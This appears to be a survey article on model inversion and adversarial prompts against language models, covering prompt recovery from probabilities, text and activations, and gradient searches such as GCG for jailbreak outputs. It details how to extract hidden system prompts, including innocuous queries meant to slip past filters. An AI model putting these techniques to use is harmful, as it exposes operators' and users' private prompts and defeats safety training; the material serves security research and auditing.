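# Model inversion and adversarial prompts in attacks on large language models

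## Language models, inversion and adversarial prompts

Model inversion is a family of attacks that use a trained machine-learning model's outputs to infer hidden information, such as a patient's genes, a passage of training text, or the input that led to a particular output. The technique began with small statistical models in medicine, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Attackers also use adversarial prompts against these models, which are inputs written or computed to make a model produce output its developer or operator did not intend. Both attacks exploit the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs, and methods for one are often useful for the other.

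### What a language model computes

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

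*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The program then draws one word at random using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this loop and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness by dividing every logit before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls to about 0.50. A program can also skip the random draw and always choose the most likely token.

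*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the chain rule for the probability of a longer output, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If x is the prompt and y is an output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, then p(y|x), the probability of y given x, is 0.2. Softmax never yields exactly zero, so before any filtering, every possible output has some probability after every possible prompt, however tiny.

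A chatbot's prompt usually consists of the operator's instructions, called the system prompt, followed by the user's messages. The user normally sees only their own messages. The model receives both parts as one sequence of tokens. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many weaknesses of these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

A model fresh from its initial training on a large body of text will continue almost anything, including a request for something dangerous. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a survey of how testers attack models to find their faults, describe the two stages that usually follow. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples so that it responds relevantly to prompts, then adjust it further using human judgements of its answers. Among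 other things, this teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. In terms of the formula, training of this kind raises the probability of a refusal after such a request and lowers that of a compliant answer. It need not erase the underlying ability, and NIST warns that attackers try to recover what these stages suppress. An adversarial prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse is a jailbreak. (Prompt injection, in which text in an application's input gains an authority it should not have, is a different attack.)

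### From drug doses to faces

The name "model inversion" comes from a medical case study. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) examined a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, so the model's inputs include a patient's genotype, age, height, weight and other details. Researchers often publish such models but keep the patient records private. Fredrikson and colleagues investigated whether someone who had the model and knew a patient's background and stable dose could work out the patient's genotype.

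The attack completes the patient's record with each possible variant and compares the model's predicted dose with the patient's actual dose. It weights each completed record by how well the prediction fits and how common the record's attributes are in the population, then returns the variant with the greatest weight. For VKORC1, always guessing the most common variant is right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time, only about 5 percentage points below a model that the team trained directly on the records to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the directly trained model did better than guessing, which is right 75% of the time. The attack probably failed there because a linear model can learn little about that gene.

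Inversion also worked slightly better on patients whose records had trained the model, by about 3 percentage points for VKORC1, but this gap is small compared with the 22-point gain over guessing. The model mostly leaked a general relationship between genes and doses, which exposes anyone whose dose and background the attacker knows, even if they were never in the dataset.

Trying every possible value is practical only when there are few of them. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart recast inversion as a search, because each face photograph they wanted to recover had about 10,300 pixels, and each pixel could be any shade of grey. They attacked three face-recognition models trained on photographs of 40 people. Given an image, each model returns a confidence score for every name. The attacker picks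 a name and starts from a blank image. The algorithm then repeatedly calculates how to change every pixel to raise the model's confidence in that name, and makes a small change in that direction. Crowd workers used the recovered images to try to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest model, they succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled workers came close to 95%. The two more complex networks gave worse images, but workers still did well above chance.

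The same paper distinguished between black-box access, where an attacker can only send queries to a model and read the replies, and white-box access, where the attacker has the model itself. This distinction recurs throughout the field. In one test, the team tried to infer which survey respondents had said they watched pornographic films, using a published decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of questions. The black-box attack was wrong about 60% of the time when it answered yes. The white-box attack, which also used the number of respondents who had followed each path through the tree, was never wrong when it answered yes, but it identified only 0.7% of those who had said they watched such films. Although its overall accuracy, 80.3%, was slightly below the 82.0% achieved by answering no for everybody, it still revealed those few people's answers.

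Model inversion produces something typical of a class rather than an actual member of the training set, as Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) stressed in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. In a face recogniser, each class is one person, so the recovered image resembles that person but is not a photograph from the training set. Inverting a model that only sorted cats from dogs would produce a generic cat or dog.

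### What the term covers now

The term has since broadened, and recent papers use it differently. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) applied inversion to deep neural networks and described earlier attempts to do so as unconvincing. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) defined inversion broadly as constructing an input that produces a given output, and applied it to language models. They aimed to recover the prompt and filter out information about the training data. By contrast, Wang and Luan's survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reserves "model inversion" for attacks on training data and places it alongside the extraction of training text.

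Attackers of language models look for three things. One is a hidden prompt, which is text the model received but the attacker cannot see. It may be another user's message or an operator's system prompt. Users' messages can be sensitive. *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that prompts to a recommendation service can contain a customer's profile and preferences. Recovering either kind of prompt from the model's outputs is called language model inversion. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) treats the two cases differently, because the attacker sees a single output from another user's message but can query a service repeatedly and collect many outputs shaped by the same system prompt.

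Attackers also try to recover training text. Memorisation means that a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, encode specific training text. Extraction means prompting the model to reproduce that text. It can produce an actual passage from the training data, whereas classic inversion of a face recogniser could not produce an actual training image.

The remaining goal, for an attacker or an auditor testing the model before release, is to find an input that produces a chosen output. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) searches for the exact input that produced a given output, but for many purposes any input that produces the output is enough, including one that nobody has ever typed.

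An attacker's access to a language model affects both inversion and adversarial prompting. Someone with the model's weights can compute p(y|x) for any prompt x and output y, and can also calculate which changes to the prompt would raise it. Black-box access varies: some services return only text, while others also give probabilities for the most likely tokens or let the user adjust the logits. Some models allow both kinds of access. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* points out that the developers of Qwen and DeepSeek publish their models' weights and also run public services, so an attacker can collect outputs from the service and study the same model locally.

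### The inverse problem

Running a model forward gives the probability of an output once the prompt is fixed. Inversion needs the reverse, the probability of a prompt once the output is fixed, and Bayes' rule connects them:

p(x|y) ∝ p(y|x) p(x)

The left side is the probability that the hidden prompt was x, given that the attacker has seen y. On the right side, p(y|x) comes from the model, and p(x) is the prior, meaning how likely x was to be the prompt before anyone saw the output. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each product by the total over all candidate prompts gives the actual probabilities. The 2014 warfarin attack has the same form, but uses the fit between predicted and real dose instead of p(y|x), and the frequency of each attribute instead of p(x).

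Suppose only three prompts are possible.

| Prompt | Prior probability | Probability that it produces y | Product | Probability that it was the hidden prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.120 | 71% |
| B | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.039 | 23% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 5% |

An attacker who has seen y and wants to know what the user typed should guess A, and will be wrong about 29% of the time. Prompt C produces y far more reliably than A does, but hardly anybody writes it. That rarity doesn't matter to someone who only wants the model to output y, so their best choice is C, which works nine times in ten.

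Both attackers need p(y|x), so a method that helps one often helps the other. They differ in their use of the prior. If all three prompts were equally common, the prior would have no effect and both attackers would choose C. In practice the prior matters a great deal, because people actually write very few of the many strange strings that might produce a given output.

More evidence can overcome the prior. Suppose the attacker can run the same hidden prompt three times, with independent random draws, and gets y each time. The attacker then cubes each candidate prompt's probability of producing y, which makes C the most likely hidden prompt at about 58%, while A falls to 38%. This is one reason an operator's system prompt, which is used for every reply, can be more exposed than a message a user sends once.

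A tester may want a prompt that produces y and that a real person might plausibly type. The tester can score each candidate x by log p(y|x) + λ log p(x), where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much plausibility counts. Setting λ to 1 gives the recovery problem, and setting it to 0 ignores plausibility. In the example, the highest-scoring prompt changes from C to A once λ passes about 0.37.

An attacker cannot check every possible prompt. With the 32,000-token vocabulary that Morris and colleagues worked with, there are about 10^45 possible sequences of ten tokens. The attacker also has to estimate the prior, p(x), because the model under attack supplies only p(y|x). This estimate typically comes from collections of prompts that people have written, and if it is poor, the result will be misleading even if the rest of the calculation is perfect.

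### How the two attacks combine

One of the two main ways to combine inversion and adversarial prompts is to use an adversarial prompt to extract hidden text. The attacker tries to provoke a reply that contains the secret, such as the system prompt or a passage of memorised training text, instead of inferring it from an ordinary reply. Wang and Luan classify attacks by direction, with jailbreaks running from data to model and extraction from model to data. In these terms, an extraction prompt runs in both directions in one exchange. If it works, the attacker may not need to calculate anything further, but still has to find out whether the model copied the text or made it up.

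Inversion can also find adversarial prompts. The attacker or auditor chooses a target output, perhaps an answer the model ought to refuse, and searches for inputs that make it likely. Safety training lowers the probability of that answer in response to the requests it covered, so the search looks for other inputs where the probability has stayed high. The 2015 face attack used the same approach, holding a name fixed and adjusting an image until the classifier's confidence in that name rose. Text is harder to adjust than an image because an attacker can darken a pixel slightly but can only replace a token with a different one.

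## Recovering a hidden prompt from a model's outputs

Every token in a prompt affects the probabilities that a language model computes for the next token, so those probabilities contain information about the whole prompt. To test how long this information lasts, Morris and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the next-token probabilities with and without the change. Further along in the passage, the probabilities of the likely tokens became almost identical, but the full lists, with each probability stored at 16 bits, still differed. Much of the remaining evidence of the change was in the tiny probabilities of tokens that the model would hardly ever choose.

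An attacker who sees only the text of a reply misses most of the information about the hidden prompt, because the text shows only which tokens the model picked. Access to the model's internal calculations gives an attacker far more.

Researchers score a recovered prompt in several ways. Exact recovery is the percentage of prompts a method reproduces word for word. Token F1 measures how many tokens the recovered and real prompts share, regardless of order, and BLEU measures how many short runs of words they share. Both run from 0 to 100. Cosine similarity compares the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and it is the easiest measure to score well on. Morris and colleagues showed GPT-4 the most likely next tokens and a few worked examples, then asked it to guess the prompt. Its guesses scored 79 for cosine similarity, but none was exactly right and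 their token F1 was 25.

### From next-token probabilities

Morris and colleagues trained an inverse model, which predicts a prompt from a model's output. They assembled a collection of 2.33 million prompts, Instructions-2M, and ran it through Meta's open model Llama-2 7B. For each prompt, they recorded the probabilities of all 32,000 possible next tokens. They then trained T5, a smaller model that converts one sequence into another, to reconstruct the prompt from these probabilities.

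T5 normally takes a sequence of embeddings, each made up of 768 numbers, so the team took the logarithm of every probability, split the list into 42 pieces of that size, and used small neural networks to convert each piece into something T5 could accept in place of a token. The training collection also supplies the prior.

The inverse model exactly recovered 27% of prompts held out from training, with a token F1 of 78. For Llama-2 Chat, the version that Meta had further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, it exactly recovered 23%, with a token F1 of 76. Near misses often kept a prompt's form but changed its names. For example, a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* came back as one about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

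Few services reveal the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens, but an attacker can rebuild them if the service lets users adjust logits. The attacker sets the temperature to zero, so that the service always returns the most likely token, and then adds a number to the logit of another token. The smallest addition that makes the service return that token equals the gap between the two logits. In the three-word example from the previous section, "cat" had a logit of 2.0 and "car" 0.1, so the service would return "car" once the attacker added slightly more than 1.9 to its logit.

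Morris and colleagues find each gap by repeatedly halving the range it could fall in. At 16 bits of precision, this takes about half a million queries per prompt. The attacker can't save many queries by skipping unlikely tokens, because recovery remained poor until the inverse model had nearly the whole list.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, cut this cost with some linear algebra. Just before it computes logits, a model holds a list of D numbers, h, called its final hidden state. The logit of token i is a weighted sum of these numbers, w_i · h, where the weights w_i are part of the model. Softmax divides every token's result by the same total, which cancels when one compares two tokens:

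log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j) · h

Every such difference is a weighted sum of the same D numbers, so any D differences that do not duplicate one another contain the same information as the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, an attacker needs to read about 4,600 probabilities instead of 100,277. In practice the team read 100 more than D, chosen at random, because some tokens were nearly redundant.

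With this saving, an attacker can read the probabilities at about 21 successive steps of a reply with the effort needed to collect one full list. Later steps help because a model often returns to parts of the prompt as it writes. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable only when the reply reached "fear".

The team named the method prompt inversion from logprob sequences, or PILS. It recovered 24% of Instructions-2M prompts from Llama-2 Chat with one step and 51% with 64 steps. The one-step result is about the same as that of Morris and colleagues' method, so the improvement comes from the extra steps. The team also tested PILS on two collections that differ from the training prompts. Exact recovery rose from 17% with the best earlier method to 60% on programming requests, and from 7% to 13% on a collection from Anthropic that includes many harmful requests. These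 gains account for the reported improvement of 2 to 3.5 times.

Newer models may be harder to invert. In matching tests on Instructions-2M, PILS recovered 45% of prompts from Llama-2 Chat but 33% from Llama 3 Instruct. Nazir and colleagues suspect the drop is due to more thorough safety and instruction training. The inverse model also adapts poorly to models it wasn't trained on. When tested on Mistral 7B Instruct, which is from a different developer, the inverse model had a token F1 of 38 on Instructions-2M, while a method that uses only text scored 61.

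### From text alone

Morris and colleagues also trained T5 to recover prompts from single Llama-2 Chat replies. It recovered no prompts exactly, but its token F1 of 65 shows that it often got many of the words. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) did much better in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* by collecting 64 replies to each prompt. Each reply is a separate random sample from the model's probabilities, so having many replies partly makes up for not seeing the probabilities.

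The output2prompt method uses T5 to process each reply separately and then combines the results, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of replies instead of its square. Training it on 30,000 prompts took about four hours on one graphics processor. It recovered 41% of Instructions-2M prompts exactly from the base version of Llama-2 and 21% from the chat version. For the base model, 64 replies were therefore more useful for recovering prompts than one complete list of probabilities. Using 256 replies instead of 64 made almost no difference.

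These results depend heavily on the test prompts resembling the training prompts. On prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online, the same inverse model recovered almost none exactly, and BLEU fell from 57 to 2.5. Cosine similarity fell only from 97 to 84, so the recovered prompts were often on the right subject.

An attacker trying to recover a system prompt can choose what to ask the model. Zhang and colleagues used four ordinary questions, each requesting 16 short answers. The questions asked the model to describe itself, suggest things to ask it, list situations where it would be useful, and compare itself with ChatGPT. None of them asked for the system prompt, so a filter that looks for suspicious queries would not flag them.

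The team trained this version on system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from the names and descriptions of apps in OpenAI's GPT Store. On other prompts of this kind, BLEU was 37, and GPT-4o judged that 99% of the recovered prompts would probably produce similar outputs to the originals. On the real system prompts of GPT Store apps, which the team ran through OpenAI's API, BLEU was only 6, and GPT-4o judged that 66% would probably produce similar outputs. These recovered prompts may be enough to copy an app's general behaviour, but their wording is far from the original.

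Some parts of a system prompt may never influence the replies an attacker collects. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as a historian but become a futurist if the user types a particular keyword. An attacker who doesn't know the keyword will see only the historian's replies and recover only that part of the prompt.

Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, try to recover a prompt from five replies without any training. They ask GPT-3.5 to propose five prompts that could have produced the replies, then run each candidate and count the words its reply shares with the originals. GPT-3.5 then describes how each new reply differs from the originals and revises the candidate accordingly. After five rounds and 230 queries, the method returns the candidate whose reply matched best. Li and Klabjan report cosine similarities 6.2% higher than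 output2prompt's on replies from Llama-2 Chat and 10.9% higher on replies from GPT-3.5, but they don't say how often the method recovers the exact prompt.

Choosing candidate prompts by their replies favours any prompt that reproduces the output, even if it differs from the hidden one. In one of Li and Klabjan's examples, the system prompt told the model to act as an artist who draws with keyboard characters. All five replies were the same drawing of a cat, and the method recovered a request for that drawing. This is a sensible guess from those replies, but it misses the general instruction.

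A later test suggests that the problem is common. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to replies from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model. The recovered prompts had a cosine similarity of only 65 to the originals, but the replies they produced scored 89 against the original replies. The method had mostly found prompts that produce similar replies rather than the original prompts.

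Two more recent methods work from a single reply. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (November 2025) uses the target model to write the recovered prompt, so the attacker must have the model's weights. The method trains an encoder that converts the reply into a sequence of vectors, which the target model takes in place of token embeddings. The encoder is needed because feeding the reply directly back into the model doesn't work, and scored a BLEU of under 5 in a test with GPT-2. The first stage of training brings together the vectors for different replies to the same prompt, which filters out some of the randomness in each reply. The second stage trains the encoder on pairs of replies and prompts.

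Across eight collections of user prompts, this method recovered 10.4% exactly from Llama-2 Chat, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt. It needed only 20–30% as much training data to match the older method. System prompts were much harder to recover exactly. Given eight replies for each, the method recovered only two of 500 (0.4%), although its results scored 94 out of 100 with GPT-4o as the judge. The paper also notes that no method of this kind can always identify a prompt from the reply alone, since "3-1" and "1+1" can both produce "2".

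Suhail and colleagues (July 2026) train an inverse model from scratch to write backwards, without using the target model's weights. They start the target on each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, let it continue for 256 tokens, and reverse the result. The inverse model learns from these sequences to predict the previous token instead of the next one. They then fine-tune it on 400 real prompts with the target's replies. Given a new reply in reverse, it continues backwards into the prompt. The attack uses one reply, but each pass through the training data requires the target to generate about 38 million tokens.

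On 100 test prompts for Qwen3-0.6B, the paper reports an "exact" score of 64.8 for its method, against 25.4 for output2prompt. This is probably an average of partial scores, since a percentage of 100 prompts would be a whole number, so it isn't comparable with the exact-recovery rates for PILS. Output2prompt scored slightly higher on cosine similarity, 89 against 86, so the new method's advantage is in recovering the wording. That advantage shrinks when the target model uses a different vocabulary. On Llama-2 Chat, the "exact" score was 17, but cosine similarity was still 84.

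In the same experiments, the chat version of Qwen was easier to invert than the base version, with an "exact" score of 65 compared with 35. Morris and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite for Llama-2. Instruction training can make a model restate the user's request less literally, but it also keeps the reply on the subject, and which effect is stronger may vary between models.

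### From internal activations

A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, for every token. Outsiders don't normally see these, but *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes two situations where they might. Some systems split a large model's layers between computers with different owners, and each computer passes its activations to the next. Auditors may also examine activations for signs of factual errors or jailbreaks. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that a participant in a split system can recover the user's prompt from the activations it receives.

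*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard GPT-type models, two different prompts lead to different final hidden states with probability one. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective. The result means that a model almost never loses information about its prompt as the layers process it, though many researchers had assumed that it does.

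The proof takes any two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. Because the operations in these models are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the two states differ. Developers set the initial weights at random, so the probability of landing in the zero-volume set is zero. Training changes the weights in small steps, and the team proved that these steps cannot turn a region with volume into a set without any. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a model's maximum length, the result holds for all of them together.

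The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of six models, and found no two final states closer than their threshold of one millionth. Someone could still deliberately build a model in which different prompts produce the same final state, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

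This result also matters for recovering prompts from probabilities. Nazir and colleagues showed that exact next-token probabilities reveal the final hidden state in a transformed form that normally loses no information. If different prompts give different states, one complete and exact list of probabilities can in principle identify the prompt. Morris and colleagues could not exactly recover about three-quarters of prompts. That would then be due more to the difficulty of finding the right prompt, and perhaps to rounding, than to missing information.

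Access to the model's activations makes the search for a hidden prompt much easier. The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, and Nikolaou and colleagues' SipIt algorithm uses this to recover the prompt one token at a time. SipIt tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first hidden state, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, a ten-token prompt takes at most 320,000 trials, although there are about 10^45 possible prompts of that length. An attacker who sees only a text reply can't check each token this way. They can test whether a whole prompt produces the same reply, but a wrong prompt may also produce it.

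SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small. Each prompt was 20 tokens long, and a tenth of them were random strings of tokens. SipIt took 28 seconds on average because it uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to try first. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. On compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, SipIt again made no errors and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

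The attacker needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. The proof implies that the last position alone would be enough in principle, but the team leaves an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

Dong and colleagues tested much longer prompts. They adjusted a set of trial embeddings until the layer's activations matched the observed ones, then replaced each embedding with that of the nearest real token. For deep layers, where this adjustment tends to get stuck, they restricted the embeddings to combinations of a smaller set of vectors. From a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation with a token F1 of 87. Roughly one token in eight was wrong, which leaves most of a patient's account readable.

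That attack used the model's weights. To attack without them, Dong and colleagues trained an inverse model on activations from their own prompts, and it reached a token F1 of 82 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) assumes the stronger attacker, a cloud server that knows the weights, runs its share of the model correctly, and tries to reconstruct what users typed.

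### Asking the model for its prompt

Morris and colleagues compared inversion with 20 adversarial prompts that ask the model to repeat the hidden text. For the base version of Llama-2, they added each adversarial prompt to the end of the hidden text. For the chat version, they put the hidden text in the system prompt with an instruction not to reveal it. The table gives their exact-recovery rates and the later results for PILS.

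| Model and test prompts | Average adversarial prompt | Best adversarial prompt | Inversion, Morris and colleagues | Inversion, Nazir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Instructions-2M | 5% | 37% | 27% | 51% |
| Base, programming requests | 13% | 62% | 11% | 48% |
| Base, Anthropic collection | 14% | 65% | 6% | 35% |
| Chat, Instructions-2M | 0% | 0% | 23% | 51% |
| Chat, programming requests | 0% | 0% | 8% | 60% |
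| Chat, Anthropic collection | 0% | 0% | 7% | 13% |

A base model often repeats earlier text word for word, so the right adversarial prompt works very well on it. However, Morris and colleagues picked the best prompt only after seeing the results. An attacker who doesn't know which one to use should expect a result closer to the average. That average is below both inversion methods except on the Anthropic collection and, by a small margin, on the programming requests, where it beats only the earlier method.

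On the chat model, none of the 20 prompts obtained an exact copy. Wording still made a large difference to how much a prompt recovered. On Instructions-2M, the best of Morris and colleagues' prompts had a token F1 of 33, while the best of the 27 that Zhang and colleagues tried scored 60. Output2prompt scored 80 in the same comparison. For the synthetic system prompts in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, the best of 12 adversarial prompts had a BLEU of 5, compared with 24 for inversion.

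Commercial chatbots may still reveal their system prompts, despite these failures on Llama-2 Chat. Suhail and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Yiming Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Daphne Ippolito, in which simple text queries revealed the system prompts of deployed models. This is more direct evidence about real services than the inversion experiments, which used open models or simulated apps. The evaluation is two years old, however, and developers have since had time to change their models and the filters around them.

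Asking the model for its system prompt is the better choice when the attacker wants the exact wording and the model will output it. This takes very few queries, requires no training, and can reveal examples or conditional instructions that ordinary replies would never reflect.

Inversion works better than adversarial prompts when the model refuses to reveal its prompt, when a filter blocks suspicious queries, or when an app accepts only questions from a fixed list. Only inversion works on a reply that someone else has published, because the attacker has no access to the conversation that produced it. But without the model's probabilities or activations, inversion usually recovers the meaning of a long prompt and not its exact wording.

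An attacker could combine the two approaches by sending adversarial prompts, collecting the refusals and partial leaks, and giving them all to an inverse model. A refusal that mentions what the model is allowed to discuss, for example, gives a clue about its instructions. Nazir and colleagues describe output2prompt and another method, DORY, as combining aspects of both approaches, but output2prompt deliberately uses only ordinary questions. The comparisons by Morris and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and the latent-space paper used adversarial prompts only as an alternative to inversion, so they don't show how much the replies to those prompts would help an inverse model.

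## Searching for an input that produces a chosen output

Inverse models often fail on prompts unlike those they were trained on. An attacker or auditor who has the target model's weights can search for the prompt instead. The search runs a candidate prompt through the model, compares the result with the target output, and changes the candidate to bring the two closer. *GPT, But Backwards* expresses this as

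x̂ = argmin Φ(f(x′), y)

Here f is the model, y is the target output, x′ is a candidate prompt and Φ is a measure of distance. The search returns x̂, the candidate with the smallest distance. Ideally, Φ is zero for the original prompt and positive for every other prompt. If other prompts can also score zero, the search may return one of them instead.

A vocabulary V allows |V|^n possible prompts of n tokens. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 2.5 billion two-token prompts. Testing 100,000 of them would cover only 0.004%, so a search needs some way to tell which changes to a prompt are promising.

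### How gradients guide the search

A model converts each token into an embedding before doing anything else with it. Calculus gives the gradient g, which shows how the distance would change if the embedding at one position moved slightly. Replacing the current token c with another token v should therefore change the distance by roughly

(e_v − e_c) · g

where e_v and e_c are the two tokens' embeddings. A single matrix multiplication gives this estimate for the whole vocabulary. The estimate is reliable only for small movements, and replacing a token is a large one, so search methods use it to make a shortlist and then run the model on the shortlisted tokens.

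Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, used this idea in a method called ARCA. It looks for a prompt x and an output o that together maximise

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o|x)

The auditor designs φ to score the behaviour of interest, such as a French prompt followed by English text. The second term, weighted by λ, favours outputs that the model would produce after that prompt. If the auditor fixes the output, only the prompt can change, and the task becomes inversion. ARCA's estimates are better than earlier methods' partly because it averages the gradient over several random tokens instead of using only the current one.

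In one test, Jones and colleagues looked for prompts that would make a model name each of the 100 US senators. ARCA succeeded 72% of the time on the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2, compared with 58% for an earlier method, AutoPrompt. On the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the figures were 58% and 50%. Some prompts exposed outdated knowledge, such as "Florida governor", which GPT-2 completed with "Rick Scott" after he had left that office. Longer outputs were harder to produce, and every method failed more than half the time on three-token toxic comments. Some of those comments may have no prompt that makes them the model's first choice.

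Later in 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to find jailbreaks, and other researchers soon applied it to harmless outputs. GCG fixes the target output y and searches for a prompt x that maximises the output's probability, p(y|x). Like ARCA, it keeps a real string of tokens throughout the search and improves the string by replacing one token at a time.

### SODA

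*GPT, But Backwards* uses a method called Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam (SODA), which searches through blends of tokens and converts them to real tokens only to check its progress. A model normally receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that token's place and a 0 everywhere else. SODA replaces this with a list of weights that add up to 1, so a position can be 60% "cat" and 40% "dog". The weights can change gradually, so gradients guide the search much better than they would if it swapped whole tokens.

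SODA starts by giving every token in the vocabulary a score of zero at every input position. Softmax converts the scores into weights, so each position starts as an equal blend of all tokens. SODA then runs the model on this blend, measures how far the output is from the target, and calculates how to change each score to reduce that distance.

A modified version of Adam, a standard optimiser, then updates the scores. Adam smooths the search by keeping running averages of the gradient and of its square. These averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam normally corrects for this, but SODA omits the correction. After each update, SODA also multiplies every score by a decay factor, 0.9 in the main experiments, so a token's score stays high only if the updates keep raising it.

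SODA then tests whether to stop by taking the highest-scoring token at each position and running the model on that real string. If the distance is zero, apart from rounding error, the search ends. Otherwise it continues, using two kinds of reset to help it escape dead ends. Every 50 steps it clears Adam's averages, which allows sudden changes of direction and temporarily larger steps. Every 1,500 steps it replaces all the scores with small random numbers.

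The main test used TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The team drew 10,000 strings of random tokens, 1,000 for each length from one to ten, and gave SODA the model's full next-token logits for each string. SODA recovered 79.5% of the strings exactly.

Decay, resets and leaving out Adam's usual correction all improve exact recovery, which fell to 20.0% without decay, 44.2% without resets and 45.5% with the correction restored. With all three changes undone, the search recovered 23.4%, about the same as the 24.6% recovered by a simple search over embeddings. Blending tokens therefore helps only because it makes the other changes possible.

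Qu and colleagues' attack on activations, adapted to logits, was the best earlier method in the comparison and recovered 19.7%. GCG recovered 11.8% and ARCA 10.1%. An inverse model recovered 3.9%, but random strings contain few patterns for it to learn. The paper describes SODA as a fourfold improvement on existing methods, although its improvement on the team's own embedding search is closer to threefold.

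Recovery also falls steeply as prompts get longer, which the 79.5% average does not show. The table shows exact recovery of random strings, by length, after up to 100,000 steps.

| Model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 Small, 85M | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
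| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

Natural text is easier to recover. On TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 87.6% of passages from Reddit comments and 95.7% of passages from children's stories, again up to ten tokens long. With 100 starting points for each search, it recovered some passages of up to 17 tokens, but the paper gives examples rather than a success rate.

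Length matters so much because SODA can't confirm any token until it has every token right. An attacker with the hidden state at each position can check tokens one at a time, as Nikolaou and colleagues' SipIt does. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a slower search of this kind on GPT-2 Small. The search exactly recovered 97.5% of ten-token passages from web pages, while SODA recovered 0.2% of random ten-token strings from the same model's logits. Web text is easier to recover than random tokens, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In the hidden-state search, the mismatch with the observed states also jumps at the first wrong token, which exposes the error, whereas SODA has no such signal partway through a prompt.

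### Why text alone often gives a substitute

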